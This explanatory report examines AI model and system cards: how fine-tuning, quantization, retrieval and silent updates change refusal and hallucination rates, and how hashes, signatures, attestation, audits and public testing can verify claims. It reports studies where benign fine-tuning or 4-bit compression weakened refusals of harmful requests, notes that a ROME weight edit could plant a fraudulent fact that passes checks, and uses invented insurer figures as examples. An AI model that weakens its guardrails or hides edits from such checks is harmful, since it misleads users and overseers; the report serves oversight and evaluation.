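Critics call disclosure "safetywashing" when it makes a company look careful without making its product safer or giving readers useful evidence. A long card of test results can create this impression even if every number is correct. Samadi argues that weaker system cards make safety language "too fluent", so that readers gain confidence without seeing the evidence or its limits.

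Mowshowitz complains that the Fable 5.2 card doesn't specify which result would have crossed Anthropic's next biology threshold, even though Anthropic gathers a great deal of data on dangerous capabilities. He thinks the final judgement comes down to "vibes". If no possible score would have changed the decision, the tests would add little to the case for release.

A similar objection applies to standard reporting forms. Vladimirova and colleagues propose a "Fairness Card" that would list the prompts, scorer, treatment of refusals and other details of a fairness test. They acknowledge that companies could complete the card as a formality, or fill it with results from carefully chosen prompts. They reply that the card would standardise what a company discloses without certifying that the model is fair. Readers could then see and dispute the choices behind a score.

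Mowshowitz's own review supports that reply. Using the published results, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's biology decision and tentatively with its assessment of misalignment risk, but disputed its decision on one of the autonomy thresholds. In disputing that decision, Mowshowitz also used an estimate from METR, an outside evaluation group, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9. Without the card, readers would have had less information to check that estimate against.

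The charge is also less convincing when a developer publishes unflattering results about its own model. In the June card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 gave more wrong answers than the older Opus 4.8 on three of four factual tests, though its net score was higher on all four. A company interested only in appearances could have published only the net scores.

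## What happens to a record when the model is changed or built into a product?

A model card describes a model's weights as released, but many people use an altered copy or a product built around them. Facts about the model's past, such as its training data, remain true of every copy, but test results may not, because fine-tuning, compression and retrieval can change how often a model refuses or hallucinates, sometimes by tens of percentage points.

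### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models from 2024 and 2025 on ordinary datasets. Two datasets contained general instructions, one coding tasks, one school mathematics problems and one medical exam questions. The researchers repeated each run with three random seeds, which produced 138 fine-tuned models. They sent each model 288 harmful requests and used a language model to judge the answers. Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the fine-tuned models.

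The choice of data made a large difference. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, raised compliance with harmful requests by more than 10 points in all 21 main test models, with a median rise of 22 points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 34% to 59% after short fine-tuning on the instruction and coding sets. The mathematics and medical sets mostly left refusals intact, but the mathematics set raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Repeating the same fine-tuning with a different seed changed the result by up to 26 points. A developer therefore can't predict a fine-tuned copy's refusal rate from the kind of data used and has to test that copy.

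Cao and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests, although the models acted on that difference less often. The tests used direct requests from two public benchmarks, so they don't show how the same models would respond to jailbreaks.

Fine-tuning can also cause hallucination. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 8,000 facts the models had already learned and 8,000 they had not, then tested them on other previously learned facts. Accuracy on those facts peaked at 93% in the smallest model, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new material. Accuracy stayed high when the training data contained only previously learned facts. On Alpaca, accuracy fell by 7.4 points from its peak and ended 2.6 points below its starting level. Freezing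 part of the model, or penalising drift from an earlier version, prevented most of the loss.

The hypothetical insurer fine-tunes its model on past exchanges with customers, which are full of facts the base model never saw, so it is closer to the riskier case. The model could also stop abstaining when it doesn't know the answer. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B for accuracy alone gave more correct answers but almost eliminated abstention.

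The card for a fine-tuned model can repeat the base model card's description of the architecture and original training data, but it needs its own figures for refusals, abstention and hallucination.

### Compression

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16. A 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the space and can run on a laptop. Often someone other than the developer makes the copy and checks only whether it still performs well on ordinary tasks.

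A check of text quality can miss a large drop in refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six small models from 2023 and 2024, including the originals. In nine versions, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst was a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose main quality score rose by 8.5 points. None of the four 8-bit copies had this problem. The largest models had about 7 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to much larger ones.

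Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave Llama-3.2-3B 400 jailbreak prompts. The original complied with 45.0% of them and a 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so the change was not a clear improvement. A 4-bit copy made with different software showed no such shift. Kaya concludes that each compressed version needs to be compared with its original, since the number of bits doesn't predict the change.

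The effect of compression on hallucination depends on the task. In *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025), 4-bit compression barely affected how well models judged most true and false statements, although one 2-bit version lost up to 40%. The effect was larger on tasks that require exact names. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) reports that some small 4-bit models invented software packages more than 96% of the time when writing commands. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), which tested AI agents, 8-bit compression did almost no damage, but at 4 bits one model's rate of invented tool names rose by about 17.6 points per task. The difference may arise because choosing between true and false leaves less room for error than recalling an exact name.

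A compressed copy of a model keeps the original's training history and intended uses, but its card needs to name the compression format and the software used to make the copy. If the model was compressed to 4 bits or fewer, the original's refusal and hallucination rates are only a guess at the copy's rates until someone repeats the tests.

### Copying the parent's card

People who redistribute a model may copy its card, shorten it or replace it. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Where both a parent model and its derivative had cards, the derivative's card was on average about half as long. About 30% of derivative models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The study measured length and wording, so it doesn't show how many cards kept the parent's safety results.

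Derivative models keep more of the parent model's structured labels than of its documentation. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), derivatives inherit on average 88.4% of the parent's tags, which record things like language and task. Identifying the parent can be harder. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a program that read only the main text of derivatives' cards found the correct base model in 54.3% of 2,055 cases. The dataset left out the cards' metadata headers, where developers can also name the base model. A reader who sees a card without its header may therefore be unable to find the original tests.

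Copying text from the base model's card can also make a record inaccurate. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) notes that derivatives' cards often extend the base model's card. A warning that the model may produce false statements remains true when copied, but if the base model's card reports that it refuses 95% of harmful requests, that figure may be badly wrong for the derivative. It also looks like a result from testing the derivative unless the card identifies its source.

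Restrictions on use can also disappear. Laufer and colleagues found that 15% of derivatives had a different licence from their parent, and that the changes tended to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones. The parent's ban on certain uses may still apply legally, even if the new card doesn't mention it.

### What the deployer adds

A deployer typically adds retrieval, system instructions and filters, and sometimes has people review the answers. Retrieval should reduce hallucination, and *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that it did overall. But on some questions that the model had consistently answered wrongly without retrieval, its answers with retrieval were right or wrong depending on how the question was worded, because the search was also sensitive to wording.

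Poor retrieval can make answers worse. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts assessed two 2024 models' answers to 200 questions. Ordinary retrieval lowered the factuality of GPT-4o's answers from 68% to 62% and of Llama-3.1-8B's from 39.5% to 38.5%. Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages. With retrieval, GPT-4o was more likely to include an essential fact if the search found it and the model cited it (66.8%, against 63.7% without retrieval), but less likely if the search missed it (56.4% against 58.1%).

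Kim and colleagues then improved the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages. In a later test, all nine models were more accurate with this version than with ordinary retrieval, but the two strongest did no better than without retrieval. Retrieval may therefore stop improving accuracy when a deployer switches to a stronger model, though the deployer may still need it for private or recent documents.

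Instructions also affect whether a model answers. In a small test in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model told to answer only from the supplied passages abstained in all 147 runs where those passages were irrelevant, including on questions it could answer from memory. The model was about six points more accurate with no passages than with ordinary retrieval, although the two tests used different instructions. The insurer might prefer the model to abstain, since a customer's policy can differ from what the model learned in training.

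Retrieval also creates errors that a closed-book test can't detect. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a model that found no mention of fundraising in its documents and so answered that none had taken place. Other answers are correct and come from the documents but leave out critical details. Filters and human reviewers may catch some of these errors, but reviewers can correct only the answers they see. The product's record should therefore include an error rate for the whole system and a rule for which answers go to a reviewer.

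### Silent updates

A hosted model can change without any action by the deployer. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change in behaviour or in the system that the provider doesn't publicly link to a named version and date. The provider may have altered the weights, a filter, the system prompt, the retrieval step or the rules that route requests between models.

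Version numbers help only if they refer to something fixed. All nine model providers in the study used dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a fixed snapshot that customers could select. Two published a list of the snapshot each general name, or alias, currently pointed to. From May 2024, DeepSeek used the alias `deepseek-chat` for several models in turn. Its change log recorded an upgrade to version 2.5, but a customer's software would have kept using the same name without any warning.

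Selecting a model snapshot doesn't necessarily keep the filters around it from changing. When Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, it announced the change but kept the model's name the same. A useful change log would give filters their own version numbers and dates.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 hosted models from 10 providers over more than four months. The researchers looked for shifts in the probabilities the models gave to possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 models, and 34 of the changes involved open-weight models. Publishing weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a hosting company serves them unaltered. The method detects changes but can't show whether answers got worse. Two providers declined to give details when asked.

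*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic tests that block an update until it meets the deployer's standards. This works when the deployer controls when the update happens. For unannounced changes, *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends repeating the same tests continuously.

### Two proposals for keeping cards current

A company would update Red Hat's proposed hazard-aware system card with each release. The card has three essential parts. A system blueprint covers the architecture, intended use and links to AI bills of materials. A hazard analysis lists possible harms, the probability of each for a given input, and the guardrails against it. A third part lists the security flaws and safety hazards that the company has fixed in the current version.

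Security teams use shared CVE numbers to identify software flaws. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose similar numbers for AI safety hazards. In ASH-2025-0142, for example, ASH stands for "AI Safety Hazard", 2025 is the year of discovery and 0142 is a running number. A companion format called HeX tracks which hazards people have reported and which the company has fixed. A deployer could use these numbers to ask whether its fine-tuned copy of a model includes a fix made to the base model.

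No central body assigns the numbers, so each company would issue its own. Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge that this could cause overlapping numbers and confusion, and they would prefer a shared public system.

Their sample change log for a health chatbot also shows how an update can go unchecked. The entry for version 1.2 is "Adjusted model parameters to reduce latency", with a note that no safety components were affected. If the adjustment involved compression, it could have changed the model's refusals even though every guardrail stayed the same. The entry would be more useful if it named the safety tests the team repeated. The log also has no entry between versions 1.0 and 1.2.

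Software could fill in much of the card during each release. It could also block a release if a guardrail had reverted to an older version or a hazard had no mitigation status. These checks would catch missing entries, but they wouldn't detect a mitigation that doesn't work.

Chae and colleagues designed their safety card for open-weight models that other people will modify. In its heritage section, they ask developers to name the exact base model and state whether they merged it with others. They also ask about upstream influence from models that supplied no weights, such as a model whose answers were used for training or one that rated the new model's output. The new model can pick up the other model's refusal style or biases. Developers are asked to identify the other model, how it influenced the new one, which behaviour it affected and, if known, what share of the training data came from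 it.

Another section is a notice to developers of derivative models. Under the notice, the safety results apply only to one release, and developers must update or replace the card, document their changes, and mark which sections remain valid. They may refer to the base model's card but not copy it verbatim. This would deal directly with inherited claims if developers followed it.

The minimum retest after fine-tuning is a spot check of key safety scenarios, which may be too small to reveal failures. If a fine-tuned model complied with 10% of harmful requests, a spot check of 20 independent requests would show no failures about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

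Hallucination shares a single tick-box with factuality in the optional section on quantitative evidence. A tick means someone evaluated it, but the box itself has no space for a rate. A developer could complete every strongly recommended section without reporting a hallucination result. The insurer would therefore need to add its own entries to either card.

### The insurer's update

Suppose that in January 2027 the insurer moves to a new version of its base model and fine-tunes it on the same past exchanges. It also replaces its document store with the new year's policies. The citation checker and output filter stay the same, and the assistant becomes version 1.5.

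| Entry for version 1.4 | Action for version 1.5 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the checker and filter | Keep | Neither has changed |
| Versions of the model and policy documents | Replace | Both are new |
| Base model's training data and licence | Replace | The new base model may differ |
| Refusal rate for harmful requests | Retest | The new base model and the fine-tuning can both change it |
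| Unsupported answers, checker off: 46 of 400 | Retest | The model and its sources have changed |
| Unsupported answers, checker on: 11 of 400 | Retest | The whole system produces this result |
| Unsupported answers caught: 35 of 46 | Retest | The same checker now sees different drafts and clauses |
| Sound answers withheld: 14 of 354 | Retest | New wording may cause different false alarms |
| Output filter's failure rate | Retest | The new model may phrase private details differently |
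| Checker can't detect errors in the documents | Keep | This follows from its design |
| Checker misses exceptions that depend on two clauses | Keep the warning and retest | The new policies may arrange exceptions differently |
| Untested in languages other than English | Keep | Nobody has tested them yet |

*AI Assurance* treats changing the model and prompt together as the riskiest kind of update and recommends testing each change alone before combining them. The same method suits changes to the model and documents. The insurer runs its 400 questions through every combination of old and new model and documents with the checker on, and claims handlers judge the answers against the documents used in that run. These invented results show how many answers contained an unsupported statement.

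| | Old documents | New documents |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 11 of 400 | 26 of 400 |
| New model | 9 of 400 | 28 of 400 |

The difference between 11 and 9 could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 11 to 28 is unlikely to be. The new documents seem to be the main cause. Perhaps the new policies list exclusions in a separate schedule that the search often misses. Going back to the old model would not help, so the insurer should look at its retrieval step first. If it released version 1.5 unchanged, it would have to record the rate as 7%, because customers would be using the new model with the new documents.

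The total can also hide changes to individual answers. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests and a fresh one, and measuring how often the outcome changes:

*D* = probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request

An outcome here is a type of response, such as answering, abstaining or transferring the customer to a person. If 58 of the 400 questions led to a different outcome, *D* would be 14.5%. Some of those changes might be improvements, so staff would need to inspect them. The measure misses cases where both versions answer but give different deadlines, so the claims handlers would have to find those by reading the answers. The fresh questions should cover anything new in the 2027 policies, since the old 400 can't test it.

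The insurer can't keep using the old documents, because they no longer match its customers' policies. Until it repairs the search, it could send questions about exclusions to a person. It should also keep the record for version 1.4, in case a customer later disputes an answer from December.

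## How can an outsider check a record?

Suppose the insurer repairs its assistant's search and publishes three claims about the new version: it runs on a fine-tuned copy of a named open-weight model, its output filter is running, and 2% of its answers contain an unsupported statement. A customer, regulator or business partner who wants to check these claims could compare file codes, test the assistant themselves or send an auditor to inspect the insurer's servers, and each method proves something different.

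### Hashes and signatures

A file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, changes if anyone alters even a single character. If a developer publishes the hash of its model's weights, anyone who downloads them can compute the hash again and compare. A match shows that the download is the file the developer named, but it doesn't show how the model behaves. The hash must also come from a safe place, because someone who broke into the download page could replace both the file and its hash.

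A digital signature lets an outsider check who signed a record and whether anyone has altered it since. The developer signs the record with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to make the check. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers could forge an unsigned bill of materials or add a harmful component to it without anyone noticing. They list protections such as signatures, hashes and append-only logs, which allow new entries but no changes to old ones.

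Signing a claim doesn't make it true. An insurer could validly sign a claim that its AI assistant never makes mistakes. The signature would still be useful in a dispute, because the insurer couldn't easily deny having made the claim.

An outsider also needs the file to compute its hash, but the insurer keeps the weights on its own servers. Grác and Ukrop note in *Unpacking AI's black box* that most users cannot check whether an AI bill of materials matches the product they received. Even an inspector with access to the weights would get a hash that differs from the base model's, because fine-tuning changes the file.

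Grác and Ukrop propose comparing the two sets of weights instead. Fine-tuning should change a model's later layers most and its early layers very little, so large differences in the early layers suggest that the model has a different parent. This check could miss small, deliberate changes. A technique called ROME can alter a single fact in a model by changing relatively few weights, and Grác and Ukrop had no method for detecting such an edit. A model edited to direct customers to a fraudulent support line might therefore pass the comparison.

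### How attestation binds a test result to a model

With attestation, software or hardware signs a record of a computation as it takes place. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, use it to make the scores on model cards verifiable. Their system relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. An accuracy test has five steps:

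1. The model's owner loads a measuring program into the protected area, and the processor records the program's hash.
2. The program reads the model and the test set and computes a hash of each.
3. It runs the model on the test set and calculates the share of correct answers.
4. The hardware signs a record that ties the two hashes and the score to the measuring program.
5. The verifier checks the signature using the processor maker's certificate, and checks that the program's hash belongs to an approved measuring program.

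The signed result has this form:

attestation = Sign(h(*M*), h(*D*), *A*)

Here h(*M*) is the hash of the model, h(*D*) is the hash of the test set and *A* is the accuracy. Changing any of the three makes the signature invalid, so the owner can't attach a good score to another model or claim it came from a harder test. The owner can keep the model and the test data secret.

The verifier has to trust the processor's maker, the measuring program and whoever vouches for the test set. Researchers have broken the protections of such processors, and anyone who stole a signing key could forge attestations.

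The hashing and signing take little time. In the longest accuracy test, they added 0.14 seconds to a run of almost 109 minutes, and the added time never exceeded 0.35%. These figures exclude any slowdown from running the test in protected hardware. The largest model tested had 14.7 million parameters, so a chat model with 8 billion would be more than 500 times larger.

Laminator can also attest which model produced an answer. This added 29 to 127 milliseconds per answer, an increase of 39% to 3,955%. The highest percentage came from a tiny model that needed less than a millisecond to answer. Hashing time grows with file size, and at the speed in these tests, a 16-gigabyte model would take roughly 26 seconds. A practical system would therefore hash the model once at startup instead of for every answer.

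A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation took place without revealing the data or relying on special hardware, but it is much slower. Duddu and colleagues cite a case in which one training pass of a simple statistical model over about 262,000 records took 72 seconds, including the proof.

An attested score can still be misleading. Duddu and colleagues note that attestation guarantees which computation ran, not that it was correct. If the test set has wrong reference answers, the hardware will sign the wrong score. The owner could also run several tests and publish only the best result. If an assistant's true rate of unsupported answers were 2.75%, a random sample of 400 questions would give a rate of 2% or less about 23% of the time. With five separate samples, the chance of at least one such result would be about 73% (1 − 0.77⁵). Announcing the test set and the number of runs in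 advance would prevent this selective reporting.

### Attesting a model's history

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) applies attestation to a model's whole history, from data preparation to deployment. At each stage, Atlas hashes every input and output, and protected hardware signs the record. Each record also contains the hashes of its inputs' records, which links the stages in a chain. If someone replaced a dataset or skipped a stage, the chain would no longer match what the verifier expected.

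Atlas stores the records in an append-only log. The verifier checks the signatures and hashes, then checks whether the expected program ran in the protected hardware, and then follows the chain of records as far back as necessary. Atlas is designed to work even if the cloud company, the model-sharing site or the developer is dishonest, but the verifier has to trust the hardware and whoever runs the log. In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time.

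*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) needs no special hardware because it makes the training platform the trusted party. A developer submits data, a model and settings, but can't run any other code on the platform. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a CycloneDX bill of materials. Anyone can upload the bill, or a file it lists, to check whether it has been changed.

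Producing the bill of materials took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. But the platform supports only certain classification and prediction tasks in one software framework, and it accepts poisoned or biased data if the format is valid. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform, which would give outsiders more reason to trust it.

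| | Laminator | Atlas | AIBoMGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it hashes | The model and the test set, training data or individual answer | Everything that enters or leaves each stage | Training data, the starting and finished models, and training results |
| What it signs | The hashes together with the result | A record of each stage, linked to earlier records | The bill of materials and the training record |
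| What the verifier must trust | The processor's maker, the measuring program and whoever vouches for the test set | The hardware and whoever runs the log | The platform's operator and its signing key |
| Reported added time | Up to 0.35% for an accuracy test | Under 8% of training time | 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per bill |
| Models tested | Small classifiers | An older language model and a tool for ranking search results | Small models for classification and prediction |

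### The AI Risk Scanning pilots

Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, developed their AI Risk Scanning framework in three pilots at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They began with a long questionnaire and ended with a short list of items that software could check.

In the Smurf pilot, the team designed a bill of materials with ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations. People had to fill it in by hand, which would be impractical for large numbers of models. Many entries relied on statements from the publisher that nobody could verify, and even a complete bill didn't show whether the model was secure.

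The OPAL pilot team tried the questionnaire on the laboratory's internal AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that was unpublished or impossible to verify. The team recommended separate questions for developers and deployers, with a source and confidence level for each answer. It also wanted to accept "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer, so that respondents would not have to guess.

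For the final pilot, the team replaced the questionnaire with 41 fields based on known attacks on models. All eight required fields concern the model's identity or the safety of its files. The team tested the scanner on a 4-bit copy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The scanner accepted an intact file, blocked a file in a format that can run hidden code, and rejected a file in which the team had changed one byte. It saved the results as signed records.

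The scanner was much less reliable at detecting contamination, which means that a model saw test questions during training. In a trial with 30 items, the method ranked a contaminated item above a clean one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nathanson and colleagues recommend using such results to decide what to investigate further, not to certify a model.

### Do these systems cover hallucination or guardrails?

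None of the four systems has attested a hallucination rate or a deployed guardrail. Atlas and AIBoMGen record where a model came from and whether anyone has changed its files. Erfan and colleagues likewise say that Atlas, AIBoMGen and Laminator contribute stronger guarantees of provenance and integrity. Nathanson and colleagues list "hallucinated entities", such as invented resources, among the threats to cover, but their framework has no field for how often these occur. It has an optional field for jailbreak results, but retrieval and deployment are outside its scope, so it would not record the insurer's output filter and citation checker.

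Laminator comes closest because it attests test scores, and its designers say it can attest anything that a Python program can measure. To attest the 2% figure, the insurer would have to run the whole assistant, including the search, the policy documents and the citation checker, in the same protected hardware as a model that judges the answers. The signed record would show that the model found unsupported statements in 2% of answers to the test questions. If claims handlers judged the answers instead, the hardware could sign only the verdicts they entered.

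A model's size may not be a serious obstacle, since Spoczynski and colleagues cite work in which protected hardware slowed language models such as Llama 2 by less than 10%. Hardware can't solve the bigger difficulty of agreeing on the questions and the judge.

### Testing through public access

Anyone with an account can check a public service by asking it their own questions. This tests the product customers use and requires no cooperation from the company. It works well for closed-book factual questions because the tester can look up the right answers.

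It works less well for the insurer's 2% claim. A customer can ask only about their own policy, and an outside researcher may not see the documents needed to judge whether an answer has support. If a consumer group recruited enough policyholders to ask 400 varied questions, it would expect eight unsupported answers at a true rate of 2%. If it rejected the claim only after finding 14 or more, it would wrongly reject a true claim about 3% of the time. It would also have only about a 73% chance of rejecting the claim if the real rate were 4%. A small public test can therefore expose a figure that is far off, but may miss one that is half the true rate.

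The guardrails on a closed service are harder to check than an open-weight model is. Someone who downloads a model can keep a fixed copy, send it any number of harmful requests and repeat the test a year later. On a closed service, the tester sees only the final answer. A refusal could come from the model's training, an input filter or an output filter, and the tester can't switch off a filter to find out which. The company could also change a filter during the test or close the tester's account for sending harmful requests.

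If the service uses an open-weight model, the tester can send the same request to a downloaded copy. If the copy complies and the service refuses, the deployer has probably added something that blocks the request, although fine-tuning could also explain the difference. Grác and Ukrop accept that such behavioural tests may be essential in some cases, but consider them too specific to each use to be standard checks on a bill of materials.

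An outsider who tests a downloaded model learns nothing about a guardrail that runs on the developer's servers, because the guardrail isn't part of the weights. If the developer's card reports that its service blocks 99% of dangerous requests, a test of the weights can neither confirm nor refute that figure. Likewise, testing the base model can't show whether the insurer's output filter works.

### Testing before release

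Government institutes and specialist testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, can check more if developers give them special access. SecureBio found the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals only because it had access to a version with the biology classifiers turned off.

The US government encourages similar access. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that, under a June order, the government asks developers of advanced AI to give it and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. Fortune (2026) describes the plan as a voluntary collaboration with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

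A month is enough to run many existing tests, but it may be too short to design new ones, investigate a surprising result and test a fix. The developer may also change the model or its filters after the institute finishes testing. The institute's report therefore needs to state which version the institute tested and which safeguards were on, just as a developer's card does.

An institute doesn't rely on the developer for its income, so it has less reason than a paid auditor to soften its findings. But where access is voluntary, an institute that published embarrassing results might receive less access next time. An institute may also keep results secret for security reasons, in which case the public learns only that a test took place.

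### Paid auditors and the White House accord

Unlike a public tester, a paid auditor can inspect servers, settings and logs, including confidential ones. However, the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire it, so a strict auditor could lose business to a lenient one. Having an independent board committee appoint the auditor for a fixed term would reduce this pressure to be lenient.

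An audit also tells readers more if the auditor has the right to publish it. If the company can suppress an unfavourable report and hire another auditor, readers will see only favourable ones. The company may have good reason to remove trade secrets and working attacks from a report, but it has little justification for removing the auditor's conclusion or the list of systems the auditor was not allowed to inspect.

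Six large companies promised to hire auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. The companies choose their own safety controls and then submit them to internal and independent external reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026).

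The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by that date to review compliance.

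The auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards they are meant to check are in place. Stan points out that they have no deadline for finishing, and none of the announced dates is for publishing their findings. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the companies' boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). A board can force its company to act on a report, but the report gives little evidence to buyers who can't read it.

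The audits may not cover hallucination either. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could examine those controls thoroughly without checking whether the model's answers are factually correct. The accord also covers only the companies that signed it, so the insurer's assistant would not be audited under it.

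### Checking the insurer's three statements

| Method | "It uses this model" | "The filter is running" | "2% of answers are unsupported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Identifies the weights, if the inspector can read the file | Identifies the filter's program file, but not whether it is running | Shows that a copy of the test report is unchanged |
| Signature | Proves that the insurer made the statement | Proves that the insurer made the statement | Proves that the insurer made the statement |
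| Attestation | Can prove which weights produced an answer | Could prove that an answer passed through the filter, if both ran in protected hardware | Could prove that a given program calculated 2% on a given set of questions |
| Public testing | Gives weak clues from the style and errors of the answers | Shows that something blocks certain answers | Gives a rough estimate for questions the tester can judge |
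| Inspection by an institute or auditor | Can trace the running weights back to the base model | Can examine logs and compare results with the filter on and off | Can judge a random sample of real answers against the documents |

The insurer could make the first statement easier to check by keeping a signed record of its fine-tuning, with hashes of the base model, the training data and the finished model. An auditor would compare the finished model's hash with a hash of the weights on the live server, because even a perfect record could describe a different model from the one customers use.

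To check the filter, the auditor could start by comparing the assistant's log of answers with the filter's log of checks. If the assistant sent 120,000 answers in a month and the filter recorded checks on 118,900, 1,100 answers had no recorded check. The auditor would next send test answers directly to the filter, such as a promise to pay a claim, to see whether it blocks the ones it should. The insurer could alter its logs, so the auditor might also send test questions to the live service without warning and look for them in the records.

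The 2% figure takes the most work to check. The auditor would draw a random sample of real questions, obtain the policy documents in force at the time and have reviewers who don't know the insurer's verdicts judge the answers. If they found eight unsupported answers in 400, the rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.0% to 3.9%. The auditor could then confirm that the insurer's figure was consistent with the sample, but not that the true rate was below 3%. The auditor would need about 1,600 answers to roughly halve the width of the interval.
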